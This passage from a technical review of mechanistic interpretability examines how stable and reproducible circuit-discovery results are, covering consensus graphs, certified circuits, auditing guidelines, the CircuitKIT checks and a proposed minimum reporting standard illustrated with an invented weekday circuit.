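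The label "noise" is too strong. In Parekh's example with three nested thresholds, 73% of all the edges found are labeled noise because only the loosest threshold kept them. If the analyst added two even looser thresholds, the same edges would appear in three of the five graphs and be labeled contingent.

Parekh therefore recommends settings that do not nest, such as pairing a strict cutoff for nodes with a loose one for edges and the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the individual graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and none of 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. It also retained more influence than the same number of top-ranked edges on 47 of the Gemma prompts and 19 of the Llama prompts. These results support the consensus better than the nested example does, although influence only estimates the effect of ablation.

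It is also useful to report how often each edge appears across random seeds, prompt samples and orders of testing. If two edges back each other up and each search keeps one of them, both may have a frequency of about 0.5. Two unimportant edges near the cutoff could have the same frequencies. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting how often the two edges appear together. A search would almost always keep exactly one of two backups, but it would keep both or neither of two unrelated edges about half the time.

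### A guarantee against changes to the prompts

*Certified Circuits* turns inclusion frequencies into a formal guarantee. The method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeat both steps many times. The experiments used 1,000 runs.
3. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if the evidence shows that more than a share c of runs would keep it. Certify it as outside the circuit if more than c would leave it out.
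4. Abstain on every other edge, and leave these out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the set of prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − c) ÷ log p, rounded down

If someone replaces r prompts and each run deletes each prompt independently with probability p, a run deletes all the replacements with probability pʳ. It then uses the same data as it would have before the change, so an edge's frequency can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above c therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − c. With c = 0.95, the guarantee covers one replaced prompt when runs delete 60% of the prompts, and 59 when they delete 99%. Because the frequencies are estimates, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

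The paper's theorem is worded more strongly than its proof supports. According to the theorem, a certified edge would be certified again after r changes, but the proof shows only that most runs would still keep it. Suppose an algorithm keeps an edge unless one particular prompt is present. Without that prompt, the edge has a frequency of 1. If someone adds the prompt and each run deletes it with probability p = 0.6, the frequency falls to 0.6. Most runs still keep the edge, but with c = 0.95 the method would abstain and drop it.

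The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. On IOI, the certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one used 12.9% of the model's edges and the ordinary one used 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. For each task, the researchers chose whichever of nine combinations of p and c gave the best results, which somewhat favours the certified circuits.

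At the highest deletion rate, a run keeps an average of one prompt out of 100, and about 37% of draws leave no prompts, so the result depends on how the program handles an empty set. An edge certified at this rate is roughly one that the algorithm would pick from almost any single prompt. This would reveal a problem with mixed templates, where an edge that matters for only 60% of prompts can pass a cutoff on average scores. In single-prompt runs, the algorithm would pick that edge only about 60% of the time, so the method would abstain.

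The guarantee does not cover the pruning threshold. Every run selects the same number of edges, so an edge certified at 10% of the graph could disappear at 5%. Every run also uses the same metric and ablation, so if either is unsuitable, the results could all be wrong in the same way.

### Guidelines and test suites

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and turn the lessons into guidelines. Its main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations in algebra. A third study found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods too different to compare.

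Under the paper's draft guidelines, researchers would publish their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format so that an auditor can recalculate the results. In the paper's invented example, auditors examine a model that flags possible heart attacks. The original study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recalculate the effects with logit difference, several supposedly important components have almost no effect, and the study's main claim fails.

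Another draft guideline is to repeat the search on a model with randomized weights or on data with scrambled labels. A circuit that also appears in either control is not evidence about the trained model. This check is especially relevant for learned masks, since pruning found an accurate circuit for a nonsense pronoun rule that the model had no reason to have learned.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks on a circuit:

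| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Patching | Performance with values from corrupted prompts outside the circuit |
| Ablation | Performance with zeros or averages outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits found on different prompt samples |
| Robustness | Performance after paraphrasing and other changes to the prompts |
| Baselines | Performance compared with random or largest-weight selections of the same size |
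| Generalization | Performance on a related task |

In one study, EAP-IG circuits for six models and two tasks had stability scores of 0.80 to 0.92. All twelve combinations reached the minimum suggested by Méloux and colleagues, but each score came from three prompt samples instead of 100. The circuits were also large, containing 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks. If the scores measure overlap between the components kept, two random selections of that size would score 0.54. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and identical circuits are 1, the scores would range from 0.57 to 0.83.

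The first two checks often disagreed. In the same twelve combinations, patching scores were all above 0.9, but ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Seth and colleagues also looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. With patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the model was more likely to comply with the harmful requests than to refuse them. Reporting only one of these tests would give a misleading impression of the circuit.

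None of the six checks varies the circuit's size, so a user could run all of them at one sparsity setting and never learn that a slightly smaller circuit fails.

### A minimum report

The failures described so far suggest eight things that a study should report:

| What to report | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every setting tried, with the circuit's size and faithfulness | A circuit close to a collapse in performance, or a size that depends on a small change in tolerance |
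| The rule that picked the setting, and whether it came before the results | A threshold tuned to match an earlier circuit |
| Overlap at matched sizes, beside the overlap of random circuits and of circuits for another task | Disagreement due only to size, or agreement due to large circuits and general-purpose components |
| How often each edge appears across prompt samples, seeds and orders of testing | Borderline edges and interchangeable backups |
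| How well each circuit performs on the others' prompts | Similar circuits that do not transfer, or dissimilar ones that do |
| Faithfulness under a second type of ablation | A score that depends on the replacement signals |
| Failed and discarded runs, listed by option | Agreement among an unrepresentative set of survivors |
| The claim, restated at the level on which the runs agree | An edge list or layer claim that only some settings support |

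The docstring task shows why the first two items belong together. A researcher who tuned τ to match the hand-found circuit would get one that fails the task, and only the full sweep would show that a larger circuit succeeds.

Researchers who rank edges can match circuit sizes by keeping the same number of top-ranked edges from each ranking. ACDC and fixed-penalty masks do not let researchers set the circuit size directly. With these methods, researchers can compare the runs closest in size and also report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains.

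### The report filled in for an invented circuit

Suppose a researcher studies how a model with 20,000 edges continues "Monday, Tuesday," with "Wednesday". In the first draft, the researcher claims that a circuit of 400 edges in the late layers computes the next weekday.

The researcher ranked the edges with EAP-IG and decided in advance to report the smallest circuit tested that recovers at least 85% of the logit difference on new prompts. The sweep gives:

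| Edges | Recovered, values from corrupted prompts | Recovered, average values |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 9% |
| 100 | 48% | 31% |
| 200 | 79% | 58% |
| 400 | 90% | 72% |
| 800 | 94% | 88% |

The rule selects 400 edges with corrupted prompts but 800 with averages, so the size in the claim needs the ablation beside it.

Next, the researcher repeats the search on 100 bootstrap resamples and keeps 400 edges each time. The average overlap is 0.63, which is below 0.8 but well above the 0.01 for random circuits and the 0.12 for circuits from an unrelated task. At an overlap of 0.63, two circuits share about 309 of their 400 edges.

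Across resamples, 825 edges appear at least once. Of these, 200 appear every time, another 125 appear in at least half of the circuits, and 500 appear in fewer than half. The 200 constant edges are not a working circuit by themselves, since they recover only 52% of the logit difference. Adding the next 125 raises this to 86%.

For the transfer test, the researcher writes prompts in a different form, such as "The day after Tuesday is". The original circuit recovers 41% on these prompts. A new 400-edge circuit found on the new prompts recovers 89% on them but only 47% on the original lists. The edges found depend on the wording, so the results don't support the claim that one circuit handles weekdays in general.

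Finally, the researcher runs 24 specifications, combining two scoring methods, three metrics, two ablations and the two wordings. Four fail because EAP's gradient is zero with KL divergence, and two never reach 85% at any size tested. The remaining 18 support the possible claims as follows:

| Claim | Share of surviving runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the circuit is in the late layers | 11 of 18 (61%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
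| The circuit includes a particular head in layer 7 that attends to the last day named | 17 of 18 (94%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

With a tolerance of 20%, the layer claim fails Mahale's rule. The head claim passes only if the failed runs do not count, so the researcher should give the figures with and without them. Ablating the head in the full model also provides direct evidence for the claim, since it lowers the logit difference by 45% on the lists and 38% on the sentences.

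The revised claim is that the model relies on this head for both wordings, while the edges around it vary with the prompts and the ablation. This claim is narrower than the original, but another analyst has a good chance of reproducing it.

### What the extra runs cost

These checks add little computing time for methods that score all edges together. Parekh built a consensus by pruning one attribution graph several times, which took 0.19 seconds and added 5.5% to the time needed to build the graph.

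Resampling can take little compute if the program stores each prompt's scores and averages different subsets of them. In *Certified Circuits*, one search on an image model took about 1 second. Repeating it 1,000 times from scratch took about 17 minutes, but reusing the stored scores reduced this to 2.4 seconds. The same approach works for EAP-IG, although testing the faithfulness of each new circuit still requires running the model.

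ACDC has no such shortcut, because each deletion changes the later tests. Bhaskar and colleagues measured five hours for one search, so 100 resamples would take about three weeks. Methods that learn masks also have to train a new mask for each resample. Researchers who use these methods may have to settle for a few repeats and report how many they ran.

A multiverse takes less compute than running a separate search for every specification, because one search can serve several metrics and thresholds. Mahale's 15,840 specifications needed only 1,320 searches.

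### Checklists and false confidence

The main objection to reporting standards is that readers may trust a circuit because it passed a list of tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* acknowledges this risk and calls its guidelines one consideration among many, not a definitive test of a study. Pass marks also encourage researchers to adjust their settings until they pass, for example by reporting a larger circuit to raise its overlap.

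In CircuitKIT's results for IOI in GPT-2 small, one discovery method scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from the known circuit. The scores alone would not have revealed this difference, and they do not show whether the method found a second mechanism or a misleading one.

A good score also may not predict what happens when someone uses the circuit to change the model. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then removed each method's lowest-ranked 30%. On the question-answering task they tested, methods with higher patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate (rank correlation −0.78). This result covers only one model and one task, but it is a reason to test circuits directly in their intended use.

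The minimum report reduces this risk because most of its items are measurements without a pass mark. In the weekday example, a reader who prefers average values can see from the sweep that the circuit needs 800 edges, even though the researcher chose 400. MIAME, a comparable standard in biology, lists the information needed to interpret and reproduce a gene-expression experiment.
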